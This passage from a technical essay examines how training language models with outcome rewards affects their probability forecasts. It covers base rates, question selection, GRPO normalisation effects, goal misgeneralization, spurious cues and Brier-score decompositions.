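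In another experiment, participants read descriptions of people from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and gave the probability that each person was an engineer. Some participants believed that 30 of the 100 were engineers, and others believed that 70 were. Their average answers were 50% and 55%, respectively.

Bayes' rule shows how far apart the answers should have been. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. The rule is

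odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is when the answer is Yes than when it is No. Each description has the same ratio whatever the mix of engineers and lawyers. Participants who believed there were 70 engineers should therefore have given odds of "engineer" that were (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.44, times higher than those who believed there were 30. For example, if the right answer for a description was 50% with 30 engineers, it was 84% with 70.

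Participants used the base rates correctly when they had no description. But when they read about Dick, a well-liked man of high ability whose description gave no hint of his job, their median answer was 50% in both groups. A model whose searches return only irrelevant news should likewise fall back on the base rate. Before training, the model in *Future-as-Label* scored about as badly as answering 50% every time, so learning to use the base rate would have been an improvement.

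Language models can apply base rates well when someone supplies them. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave six model set-ups problems that stated a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30% and the error rates of a test. The models' answers were close to what Bayes' rule gives. On just four problems where the numbers were part of a story instead, GPT-4o mini was off by 11 percentage points on average and Qwen3-8B by 30. A forecasting question doesn't usually come with a base rate, so the model also has to work out which past cases are relevant.

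### The outside view

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, proposed a way to correct intuitive forecasts. The forecaster first picks a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, and finds out how they turned out. She then estimates the present case from its details and moves that estimate towards the class average. The less reliable her estimates are, the further she should move it.

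Suppose an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, while novels of its type sell 4,000 on average. If she can tell which of two novels will sell more 80% of the time, a rough index of her accuracy is 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. Her corrected estimate is

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

If her impressions had nothing to do with sales, the index would be zero and her best guess would be 4,000 for every novel. Forecasting the same number every time is correct when the evidence doesn't help predict the outcome.

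This approach is now known as the outside view. Its opposite, the inside view, bases a forecast on plans and scenarios for the case at hand. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* attributes overly optimistic predictions to the inside view. *The outside view* describes how Kahneman, while writing a textbook with colleagues, asked an expert in the group about similar teams. The expert had just given an estimate much like everyone else's, but he recalled that about 40% of those teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The textbook took eight years.

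Choosing a reference class takes some knowledge of the subject. For the question about tariffs on India, the class might be all American tariffs, the current administration's tariffs, or tariffs under active negotiation. Kahneman and Tversky point out that a broad class gives a better estimate of the average but may include cases too different to be useful. They also acknowledge that some events have few useful precedents and that they had not systematically tested their procedure.

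### What strong forecasters do

Later evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments for the American intelligence agencies. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of its leaders, co-wrote two studies of what its best forecasters did differently.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four years of experiments that randomly assigned forecasters to receive training or not. The training took less than an hour, included advice on using reference classes, and improved Brier scores by about 6% to 12%, depending on the year. But in the first year a different course, on building scenarios and questioning assumptions, worked just as well, so the experiments don't show that base rates were responsible for the improvement.

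In the fourth year, trained forecasters also ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Their forecasts had an average standardised error of 0.17 when they reported using a reference class and 0.37 when they ticked nothing. The principles about political knowledge, such as knowing the main players and what they want, had no overall link with accuracy.

People may not remember accurately how they reached a forecast, so Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, trained a classifier to detect reference classes in forecasters' written explanations. In the Good Judgment data, this measure's correlation with accuracy was 0.32, the highest of any feature they examined. Among 485 paid online workers in another tournament, it was 0.18. Good forecasters therefore tend to mention reference classes. But they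 also write longer explanations, and the classifier mostly picks up words such as "last", "year" and "average", so some of the correlation may reflect effort.

Developers now give language models the same advice. In *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues tell the model to establish a base rate before considering the specifics, so that "a vivid but unrepresentative story" doesn't dominate. *Forecast-Dojo*, also by Ye and colleagues, uses almost the same wording. A model that starts from a base rate may therefore just be following instructions. But the instructions don't supply the base rate, and a model could learn from training to use either the frequency of similar events or the share of its training questions that resolved Yes.

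### "Nothing ever happens"

People who follow the news online have a slogan, "nothing ever happens", for the simplest form of the outside view. It is often a good starting point, since most forecasting questions ask whether something will change, and most things don't change within a few weeks.

One tournament question in 2019 was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile between 20 June and 30 September. One forecaster argued that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind had been in 2017. Karvetski and colleagues expect looking at past launches, as the second forecaster did, to work better over many questions, though they accept that insight into an unusual leader will sometimes beat a crude reference class.

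A forecaster who relies on base rates will miss nearly all the exceptions. Kahneman and Tversky accept this because a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional outcomes only by also predicting many that don't happen. Relying on base rates makes sense for improving the average score, but the exceptions may be what the user most wants to know about.

A model can rely on base rates for rare events and lose little on its Brier score. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions that have a 50% base rate and 50 that have a 5% base rate. Answering every question with its base rate scores 0.149 overall, and perfect foresight about the rare events improves this only to 0.125. A forecaster who still uses the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the other questions scores about 0.10.

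Training on outcomes also resembles the conditions in which people learn base rates best. Kahneman and Tversky describe studies of weather forecasters whose ranges for the next day's temperature contained the actual temperature about as often as the forecasters claimed. The forecasters saw the same patterns recur and soon found out what followed, so they learned how often each outcome came after each pattern. A model trained on thousands of settled questions gets similar feedback, but the patterns in those questions include the habits of question writers as well as the behaviour of governments and armies.

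### What the choice of questions adds

Every training question is one that somebody chose to ask and include. Let x be whatever the model uses from the question and the evidence. What it can learn from the outcomes is the chance of Yes given x and given that someone asked the question. In odds, with the vertical bar meaning "given", Bayes' rule splits this into two parts:

odds(Yes | x, asked) = odds(Yes | x) × P(asked | Yes, x) / P(asked | No, x)

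The last fraction, or selection factor, is how many times more likely the question was to enter the set if the answer is Yes than if it is No. If people ask a question in advance and know nothing relevant beyond x, the factor is 1, and the model learns only about the event.

The factor can be very large when questions are written in hindsight. Suppose the chance of a body turning up in a particular trash can is one in 10,000, and someone writing questions from news reports is 10,000 times more likely to ask about it if it happened. The correct probability within that question set is then about 50%. The question about a civil war in Sudan before 2036 could only have been in the dataset if the answer was Yes, so the factor was infinite.

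Even when questions are written without hindsight, the choice of questions also affects the forecasts of a model that uses little of what it reads. Suppose the model uses only the fact that a question asks whether something will happen by a deadline. Its forecast then depends on which possible events people chose to ask about. It will learn to give higher probabilities if its training questions come from a site whose users like close contests than if they come from one whose users like long shots.

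Using the selection factor is sensible as long as people choose questions in the same way. A company that forecasts only for one tournament would be foolish to ignore that tournament's usual Yes rate. But the factor stops being valid when people choose questions differently, and a user who asks about a single event has no reason to want it in the forecast.

### Correcting for a new Yes rate

If a forecaster's probabilities are right for one Yes rate, b, there is a simple correction for another, b′:

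new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)]

This is the same reasoning as in the experiment with engineers and lawyers. The likelihood ratio stays the same, so only the prior odds change.

For example, suppose a model trained on a set where 27% of questions resolve Yes gives a 40% chance to a question from a balanced set. Its forecast has odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.667. The prior odds are 0.27/0.73, or 0.370, in the training set and 1 in the balanced set. The corrected odds are 0.667 ÷ 0.370, or 1.80, which is a probability of about 64%.

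| Forecast learned at a 27% Yes rate | Corrected for a 50% Yes rate | Corrected for a 10% Yes rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 3% |
| 27% | 50% | 10% |
| 40% | 64% | 17% |
| 80% | 92% | 55% |

The correction keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination.

It also assumes that the evidence looks the same within the Yes cases of both sets, and within the No cases, so that the sets differ only in their proportions of Yes and No cases. This would hold if someone balanced the original set after the outcomes were known by keeping every Yes question and a random 37% of the No questions. A Yes question would then be 2.7 times as likely to be kept as a No question, and the correction multiplies the odds by the same factor.

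Discarding other questions to balance the set doesn't change the chance an event had beforehand. If that chance was 40%, a forecaster who answers 40% is accurate but will score worse on the balanced set than one who corrects the forecast to 64%.

The assumption fails if someone balances the set by reversing the wording of a random half of the questions. The Yes rate again becomes 50%, but if the correct forecast for a question was 40%, it is still 40% when the wording is unchanged and becomes 60% when the wording is reversed. The correction would wrongly raise these forecasts to 64% and 80%.

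The correction also fails when someone adds questions of a different kind. In the ForecastBench samples, about 12.5% of questions from forecasting sites resolved Yes, compared with 42.5% of those from data series. An equal mix of the two has a Yes rate of 27.5%. Applying the correction to the whole set would raise a 10% forecast for a ceasefire to 23%, only because the set now includes questions about share prices.

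Longer deadlines raise the Yes rate too, but by different amounts for different events. An extra month makes a resignation more likely but doesn't affect an election due next week. To adjust a forecast properly, a forecaster needs to know both the current Yes rate and why it changed.

### When a base rate is a shortcut

In the conclave that Paleka and colleagues imagine, a forecast of 1% for every cardinal is perfectly calibrated because a conclave elects one pope. But it would not help a newspaper decide whose biography to prepare, because it gives every cardinal the same chance and so has an AUC of 0.5. A forecast that favours five front-runners is less well calibrated but has an AUC of 0.98.

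A model trained only on questions about groups of five front-runners like these would learn a Yes rate of 20%. If it then gave each of the 100 cardinals a 20% chance, its forecasts would imply 20 popes. The 1% figure avoids this because it comes from how conclaves work, not from which cardinals people ask about. However, it ignores any evidence about who is ahead.

A base rate is knowledge when it describes a kind of event and the forecaster adjusts it to the evidence in each case, but a shortcut when it describes only the question set. A model's answers to related questions can show which kind it is using. A model that has learned that tariffs seldom change within six weeks might give a 15% chance that the tariffs on India will end by 1 March and an 85% chance that they will still be in force. It would raise the 15% if the two governments announced a draft agreement. A model that has learned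 only that most answers are No would give both questions a low probability, with or without the agreement.

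## What an outcome reward reinforces

Outcome training reinforces whatever made some rollouts score better than others. Expecting the answer to be No is likely to be among the first habits it reinforces, because every question in the set contributes to it. Outcomes reinforce knowledge about particular kinds of event much more weakly.

### Why a model learns the Yes rate early

Suppose a model's forecasts average 40% on a set of questions where 27% resolve Yes. Under the Brier score, each outcome pushes its forecast up or down, and these pushes average −0.13, so lowering every forecast improves the score. Every question contributes to this adjustment.

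An error about one kind of event is harder to correct than an error that affects every forecast. Outcomes with a 27% chance of Yes have a standard deviation of about 0.44, so it takes about 80 of them to distinguish a 10-point error from luck (at two standard errors). Turtel and colleagues trained each model in their comparison of scoring rules for 200 steps of 32 questions, or 6,400 questions in total. If every forecast were 10 points too high, training would include 80 relevant outcomes by the third step. If only forecasts about trade negotiations were too high, and these made up 1% of the questions, the whole run would include 64. Sampling eight rollouts per question doesn't help, because all eight share one outcome.

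Neural networks that learn from labelled examples also tend to learn overall frequencies first. Rubruck (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that early in training, a network's answers match the overall mix of labels regardless of the input. The paper proves this for one simple type of network and shows it in more complex image classifiers. Those networks start untrained, whereas a language model has already learned a good deal about tariffs and elections, so the parallel is only suggestive.

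By the same arithmetic, outcome rewards favour good habits that apply widely. Reading the settling criteria closely could help on most questions, as could checking whether a decision is due before the deadline, so outcomes from all those questions would reinforce these habits. But a model can't learn well from a few thousand outcomes how particular kinds of event behave. It has to already have most of that knowledge or find it in the news.

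One way to reduce the noise is to replace the outcome with a market price. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), Levy trained small Qwen models on 512 Polymarket questions, with a reward that was highest when the forecast equalled the price. If the price is 25%, the target is always 25%, instead of 100% a quarter of the time and 0% otherwise. The trained models beat the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet when both had only a few paragraphs of information. But a model trained this way learns what traders believe, including their mistakes.

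Ye and colleagues kept the outcomes but used each one several times by having the model forecast the same event on different dates. Training on 3,965 event-date pairs gave a Brier score of 0.626 (on a scale from 0 to 2), compared with 0.668 for training on one date for each of the same 1,028 events. The gain was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. Since both runs used the same outcomes, noise in those outcomes can't have been the only limit on learning. The extra dates gave the model more varied evidence. They also meant it repeated each question less often for the same amount of training, which may have reduced overfitting.

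### Inside one group of rollouts

Suppose GRPO samples a group of four rollouts for the same question, and they end in forecasts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If the answer is No, their Brier penalties are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.16, with an average of 0.075. Each rollout's advantage is the average penalty minus its own, so the forecast of 0.1 gets 0.075 − 0.01, or +0.065. Training reinforces the rollouts with positive advantages.

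| Forecast | Advantage if No | Advantage if Yes | Average at a 25% chance of Yes | The same average after dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.010 | +0.51 |
| 0.2 | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.010 | +0.37 |
| 0.3 | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.010 | −0.07 |
| 0.4 | −0.085 | +0.215 | −0.010 | −0.80 |

If the true chance of Yes is 25%, the lowest forecast earns the highest reward three times in four, when the answer is No. The highest forecast does best the rest of the time, and by a larger margin. On average, training therefore favours 0.2 and 0.3, which are equally close to the true chance. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group's average reward doesn't distort this result, and only multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G for a group of G rollouts.

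The average advantages are tiny compared with the advantages from any single outcome. The forecast of 0.1 gets either +0.065 or −0.235, averaging only −0.010. It would take about 170 such questions for that average to differ from zero by one standard error. With fewer questions, a run of No answers can easily teach the model to forecast too low.

### Dividing by the spread

The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in the group. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.057 if the answer is No and 0.168 if it is Yes. Dividing by it makes the advantages from both outcomes about the same size, so the rare Yes no longer makes up for the frequent No. The table's last column shows that this favors the lowest forecast by a clear margin.

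Training now works as if the true chance of Yes were about 10%. Dividing the chance of each outcome by the spread that goes with it gives Yes a weight of 0.25/0.168, or 1.5, and No a weight of 0.75/0.057, or 13.2. Yes therefore has about 10% of the total weight.

The distortion grows as the model follows it. If all the forecasts in a group are close to some value p, the spread of their scores is proportional to 1 − p when the answer is Yes and to p when it is No. Putting these into the same calculation gives

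odds of the new target = true odds × odds of the current forecast

If the true chance is 25% and forecasts are around 25%, the new target has odds of 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, a probability of 10%. Once the forecasts reach 10%, the target falls to about 4%, and it continues towards zero. If the true chance is above 50%, the forecasts move towards 100%. The log score gives the same formula.

A forecaster with no information beyond a Yes rate of 27% would therefore drift from answering 27% to every question, which is defensible, towards answering 0% to every question.

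Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this behaviour in an artificial test. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of Yes, and trained a minimal model that could answer with any whole percentage from 1% to 99%. With division, the model learned to answer 1% for every category with a true chance below 50% and 99% for every category above it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without division. Its AUC was also lower (0.75 compared with 0.82), because a forecaster with only two answers can't rank the events within each half. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, was the same with and without division, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem.

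They then trained a small Qwen model to predict whether reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in cells. With division, calibration error was 0.292 and accuracy was 67%. Without it, calibration error was 0.036 and accuracy was 68%. They used the log score in both experiments.

Ye and colleagues ran the same comparison on forecasts of real events. With the Brier score as the reward, the model's Brier score was 0.763 with division and 0.673 without it. With the log score as the reward, its Brier scores were 0.779 and 0.687. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with division made the forecasts worse than no training. Part of the first gap comes from 121 unusable answers out of 3,188, which each received the worst possible score, but the models trained with the log score produced very few of these. Division mostly harmed calibration, making the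 forecasts too confident in these runs, and had no significant effect on how often the outcome the model rated most likely was the right one.

The distortion can also make forecasts too cautious. If the true chance is 25% but the model's forecasts start around 70%, the formula gives a first target of 44%, which is too close to 50%. Ye and colleagues prove that with more than two possible answers, the division can also shift probability from one answer to another. Because the division is easy to remove, these results are stronger evidence against one version of GRPO than against training on outcomes.

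### Credit for reasoning that may not have helped

Even without division, the reward doesn't depend on how the model reached its number. Ye and colleagues show that a forecaster's expected loss, compared with the best forecast possible from all the available news, has two parts. One comes from failing to find useful evidence, and the other from reporting the wrong probability given the evidence it found. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the parts are

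(q − h)² + (h − p)²

where q is the best probability given all the news, h is the best given what the model found, and p is its forecast. In the earlier example, where half the questions had a 10% chance of Yes and half had a 50% chance, a model that finds nothing and answers 30% to all of them has reported its knowledge perfectly, so the second part is zero. The first part is 0.2², or 0.04, on every question. The reward would rise if the model searched better, but a low score doesn't tell it that poor searching was the cause.

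Turtel and colleagues' comparison of scoring rules suggests that longer written reasoning was not the main source of improvement. They trained five versions of one model with different proper scores as the reward. The model's responses averaged 663 tokens (words or parts of words) before training, and the five versions' averages ranged from 363 to 2,692 afterwards. All five improved on the original model's Brier score of 0.186, and the version that wrote the least did slightly better (0.168) than the one that wrote the most (0.173). Length is a crude measure of reasoning, and each result comes from a single training run. But the results are consistent with a biology experiment by Igoe and colleagues, in which a model trained to answer without written reasoning did slightly better than one that wrote it out.

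Bereket and Leskovec also caution that calibrated predictions needn't come from rigorous reasoning about uncertainty in the model's text.

### What happens when the right choice is rare

Training can strengthen only what appears in some of the rollouts. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how much this limit matters in a game with an exact right answer.

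In the game, a player must open a locked chest with a key or a hammer. In 95% of games, the key works four times in five and the hammer never does. In the other 5%, the lock has changed and only the hammer works. When the key fails, the player can't tell whether the cause is bad luck or a changed lock. A failure is five times as likely if the lock has changed, so by Bayes' rule each failure multiplies the odds of a changed lock by five. The probability rises from 5% to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If the player has one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice once this probability passes 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then switches.

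The team trained small language models from scratch on nine million games by a scripted player that switched to the hammer with these probabilities. The models copied this well, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. The team then trained them with reinforcement learning, rewarding them only for winning, without dividing by the spread.

A reward that mostly goes to the familiar choice doesn't have to entrench it. Although the key usually works, training moved the models towards the better choice in both directions. Use of the hammer after one failure fell from 22% to 10%, while after two failures it rose from 56% to 77%. With locks that changed in 30% of games, where one failure is enough reason to switch, hammer use rose from 67% to 84%. On new problems, training closed 74% to 95% of the gap between the original models and the best possible play.

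The results changed when the original models had seldom seen anyone switch in time. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues replaced most of the scripted player's games with games by a player who kept trying the key until it had failed four times. When the hammer appeared in one of every 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 training runs with small groups learned to switch. When it appeared in at most one of every 232, none of 90 runs learned to switch. Those 90 runs kept rewarding the key, which reduced the small probability that the models had given to the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

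The team could predict which runs would succeed by counting the groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. If one attempt has a probability w of doing this, a group of N attempts contains such a win with probability

1 − (1 − w)ᴺ

The expected number of successful groups in a run is the sum of each group's chance of success. Across 400 runs, those with about 35 expected successful groups had an even chance of learning to switch. The chance was about one in ten with 10 and about nine in ten with 80. With the same total number of attempts, groups of 256 worked in only 1 of 10 runs, while groups of 4 or 16 worked in 9 of 10, because a second win in the same group adds little. Whether the switch is too rare to learn also depends on the amount of training. With four or eight times as much, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that none of the 90 runs with less training had learned.

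Most runs learned to switch to the alternative tool either for all nine kinds of obstacle in the test or for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a certain obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general rule from its successes on other obstacles. This is encouraging for outcome training, since a general method of forecasting could spread from one subject to another in the same way.

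Some of these results don't carry over to probability forecasts. A player who is 57% sure that the lock has changed should always use the hammer, but a forecaster who is 57% sure should answer 57%. A proper score would have given the models no reason to abandon their original hedging. The figure of 35 groups doesn't carry over either. In the game, a model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, but it can learn from a group of probability forecasts whenever the forecasts differ. Free-form questions are closer to the game, because often no rollout contains the right answer. The models were also tiny, with at most 85 million parameters. A general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters couldn't play the game well enough to be worth training.

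A useful way of forecasting still has to turn up in the rollouts before training can strengthen it. Suppose that for one question in 20, a change has a 60% chance of happening and the news contains subtle signs that it is likely, which the model notices in one rollout in 100. Over 6,400 questions with eight rollouts each, about 25 groups would contain a rollout that noticed the signs, and the change would happen in about 15 of those. When questions resolved Yes, training would also favour the higher forecasts in groups where no rollout had noticed any signs. But that would only push the model towards higher forecasts in general, and the many questions that resolved No would push it back down.

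### Cues that accompany success

Agents can also learn the wrong lesson from a correct reward. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained this way reached the coin in 59% of levels, barely more than the 56% for a program that only made random moves to the right. In one case, the agent kept jumping against the right wall with the coin in view behind it.

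Running right and seeking the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not teach the agent to prefer the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level after training with them scattered over only the rightmost fifth.

Some forecasting questions resolve Yes, so the training set already includes exceptions to the rule that nothing will change. But a model learns less from each exception than an agent learns from a misplaced coin, because running past a coin is plainly a mistake, while a forecast of 10% for something that then happened may have been exactly right.

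Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, studied a similar problem in a language model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for running code. They added a meaningless cue to the factual questions, such as a tag that looked like an entry in a web index. When they put this tag on school maths problems, the model searched the web on 40% of them, compared with 1% without the tag. The tag had never appeared on a maths problem in training, so training had given the model no reason to ignore it.

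The shortcut formed only for web searches, which the model learned to use well during training. Cues on the maths problems didn't make it run code unnecessarily, apparently because it made little progress on maths. The cue's meaning also mattered, since a cue that looked like computer code raised the rate of unnecessary searches on factual questions by at most 3.5 percentage points. A model can therefore pick up a shortcut as part of getting better at a task, so a rising score isn't evidence that it has avoided one.

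Yang and colleagues also varied how closely one of the cues, an instruction about how to format the answer, went with factual questions.

| Share of training questions with the cue that were paired with search | Extra searches on advanced maths problems | Extra searches on school maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
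| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect largely vanishes between 80% and 70%, but the team tested only one cue, with one training run per row, and says the threshold may not generalise. It would be reassuring if forecasters also ignored cues below a similar level, since many question sets have a Yes rate of 20% to 30%.

In the maths task, the cue offered no advantage because the model could tell from the problem itself that it didn't need the web. In forecasting, however, even a weak cue improves the score if the model has nothing better to go on. If questions with a certain phrase resolve No 60% of the time, forecasting a 40% chance of Yes instead of 50% improves the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24. A proper score should therefore reward weak cues as well as strong ones, although weak ones take longer to learn. The best protection against this is evidence that predicts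 the outcome so well that the phrase adds nothing.

### Rewarding the reasoning

Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut by adding a second reward. A separate language model judged whether each use of a tool was necessary, and the agent lost half a point for each one that wasn't. The cues then raised the rate of unnecessary searches by at most 0.3 percentage points, and accuracy on maths problems with the cues improved. This worked well partly because it is easy to judge whether a maths problem needs a web search, but it is much harder to judge whether an argument about a ceasefire is sound.

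Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, tried to reward sound reasoning in forecasts. They gave the model a tool for condensing its research into notes and continuing from those alone, which split each rollout into stages. A language model that didn't know the outcomes graded each stage on the choice of searches, the treatment of evidence, the inferences, the basis for the probability, and the accuracy of the notes. Fabricated facts and certain other serious errors brought a reward of −1 regardless of the other grades.

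The study tested versions of a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on 229 questions from ForecastBench and 126 from Polymarket. It used GRPO, which compares each reward with a group average, and PPO, an older method that uses a learned estimate instead.

| Version | ForecastBench, Brier score | Polymarket, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, without the note-taking tool | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Rubric reward with PPO, without the tool | 0.197 | 0.238 |
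| Rubric reward with GRPO, without the tool | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Trained on examples of using the tool | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| The same, then rubric reward with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| The same, then rubric reward with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |

The best version came close to the market's score of 0.134 on the Polymarket questions. But without the tool, PPO made no difference on one test and worsened the score on the other, and with the tool, GRPO barely improved the Polymarket score. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 on 126 questions could easily be luck.

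The improvement on ForecastBench is larger, from 0.192 to 0.151. The rubric reward didn't depend on the outcomes, so this stage of training could not have taught the model how many of its training questions resolved Yes. The model may have picked up the judge's assumptions about how often things change, but it didn't simply become more cautious. It gave more than 90% to one side on 26 of the Polymarket questions and was right every time.

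The experiment can't show whether rewarding both the reasoning and the outcome would help, because the rubric replaced the outcome reward. The main results also don't include a version trained on outcomes for comparison. Chai and colleagues prove that grading each stage can reduce the noise in training without biasing it, but only if the grades match, on average, the final forecast's eventual reward. A judge that grades persuasive arguments above accurate ones would not meet this condition.

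Their own evidence casts doubt on whether the condition holds. Before designing the rubric, they examined 150 rollouts by leading models on 30 Polymarket questions for faults such as overstated evidence and faulty logic. Rollouts with these faults were right about as often as those without. The team takes this as proof that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning, but if the faults made no difference to accuracy, correcting them would not improve forecasts either. More likely, the faults do reduce accuracy, but 30 questions were too few to show it and counting only right and wrong answers hid it, since a faulty argument for No usually reaches the right answer when most questions resolve No. Comparing rubric grades with Brier scores over several thousand settled questions would show whether the judge rewards reasoning that leads to better forecasts.

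## How much of the improvement goes beyond matching the Yes rate

In the most detailed breakdown so far, somewhat more than half of the improvement from outcome training came from correcting the general level of the forecasts. A little over a third came from better separating events that happened from events that didn't. Few other studies report enough detail to make the same split.

### Splitting the Brier score

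The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the standard way to split a Brier score in 1973. Put forecasts with similar probabilities into groups. Then, in the form that Igoe and colleagues use,

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the squared gap between a group's average forecast and the share of its questions that resolved Yes, averaged over all the questions. Discrimination is the squared gap between that share and the Yes rate of the whole set, averaged in the same way. It is subtracted because separating likely events from unlikely ones lowers the score. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), the score of the best constant forecaster, and no forecaster can change it. Murphy called miscalibration "reliability" and discrimination "resolution". The formula is exact when the forecasts within each group are identical.

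Suppose a model answers ten questions, four of which resolve Yes. It gives five of them an 80% chance of Yes, and three of those resolve Yes. It gives the other five a 40% chance, and one of those does. Training then lowers every forecast by 20 points.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (80% and 40%) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
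| After training (60% and 20%) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Constant (40%) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Before training, the model scored only as well as the constant forecaster. After training, it scored clearly better, although it had learned nothing about which of the ten events would happen.

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) starts by writing the Brier score as the variance of the errors plus the squared difference between the average forecast and the Yes rate. Moving every forecast by the same amount doesn't change the variance, so it can improve the score by at most the squared difference. In the example, this is (0.6 − 0.4)², or 0.04. For a shift to improve the score by 0.02, the average forecast has to start at least 14 points away from the Yes rate.

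A model can also be badly calibrated even if its average forecast matches the Yes rate. It might give 95% to events that happen 80% of the time and 5% to events that happen 20% of the time. Moving its forecasts towards 50% would then help, but raising or lowering them all would not.

### What can and can't change AUC

AUC depends only on the order of a model's forecasts. Lowering every forecast by 20 points doesn't change that order, and neither does any other correction that keeps higher forecasts higher. So a model can't raise its AUC by learning the Yes rate or by becoming more cautious on every question.

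A model can raise its AUC by becoming more consistent. Suppose its evidence supports 40% for one question and 20% for another, but each answer randomly comes out 15 points too high or too low. A quarter of the time, it will answer 25% to the first question and 35% to the second, ranking them in the wrong order. If training makes the answers more consistent, the ranking improves even though the model has learned nothing new about the events. Averaging several answers from the untrained model would have much the same effect.

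A higher AUC therefore can't come from a uniform shift alone, but it could come from shortcuts such as ranking questions by their deadlines.

### Five rewards on the same questions

Turtel and colleagues report the fullest set of measures in their comparison of scoring rules. They trained versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that differed only in the reward, using 7,076 questions, and tested them on another 965. The Yes rate was 27.0% in the training set and 28.5% in the test set. The questions covered politics, business, science and sport, with deadlines 7 to 90 days away, and each came with summaries of earlier news.

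Besides the Brier and log scores, they tried three other proper scores. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). Of the two beta scores, Beta(2,8) is most sensitive to errors at low probabilities and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%.

The team also estimated how much of each improvement came from changes in bias, noise and information, using a statistical model that Satopää and others introduced in 2021. Bias is a systematic tendency to answer too high or too low, noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcomes, and information is variation that is correlated with them. The last three columns give the reduction in Brier score from each source, as a percentage of the untrained model's score.

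| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | – | – | – |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 5.75 | 0.44 | 3.70 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 6.06 | 2.60 | 1.29 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 6.35 | −0.38 | 2.16 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 6.63 | 0.36 | 1.90 |
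| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 3.73 | −1.57 | 3.68 |

The best constant forecast would have a Brier score of about 0.204. The untrained model beat that by 0.018, and training with the Brier reward increased the margin to 0.039. Of the estimated improvement from that training, 58% came from less bias, 37% from more information and 4% from less noise. With the log reward, which gave nearly the same Brier score, information contributed only 13%. Bias was the largest source under all five rewards, though only barely under Beta(8,8). The trained models also used low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, which is consistent with having learned that most answers are No.

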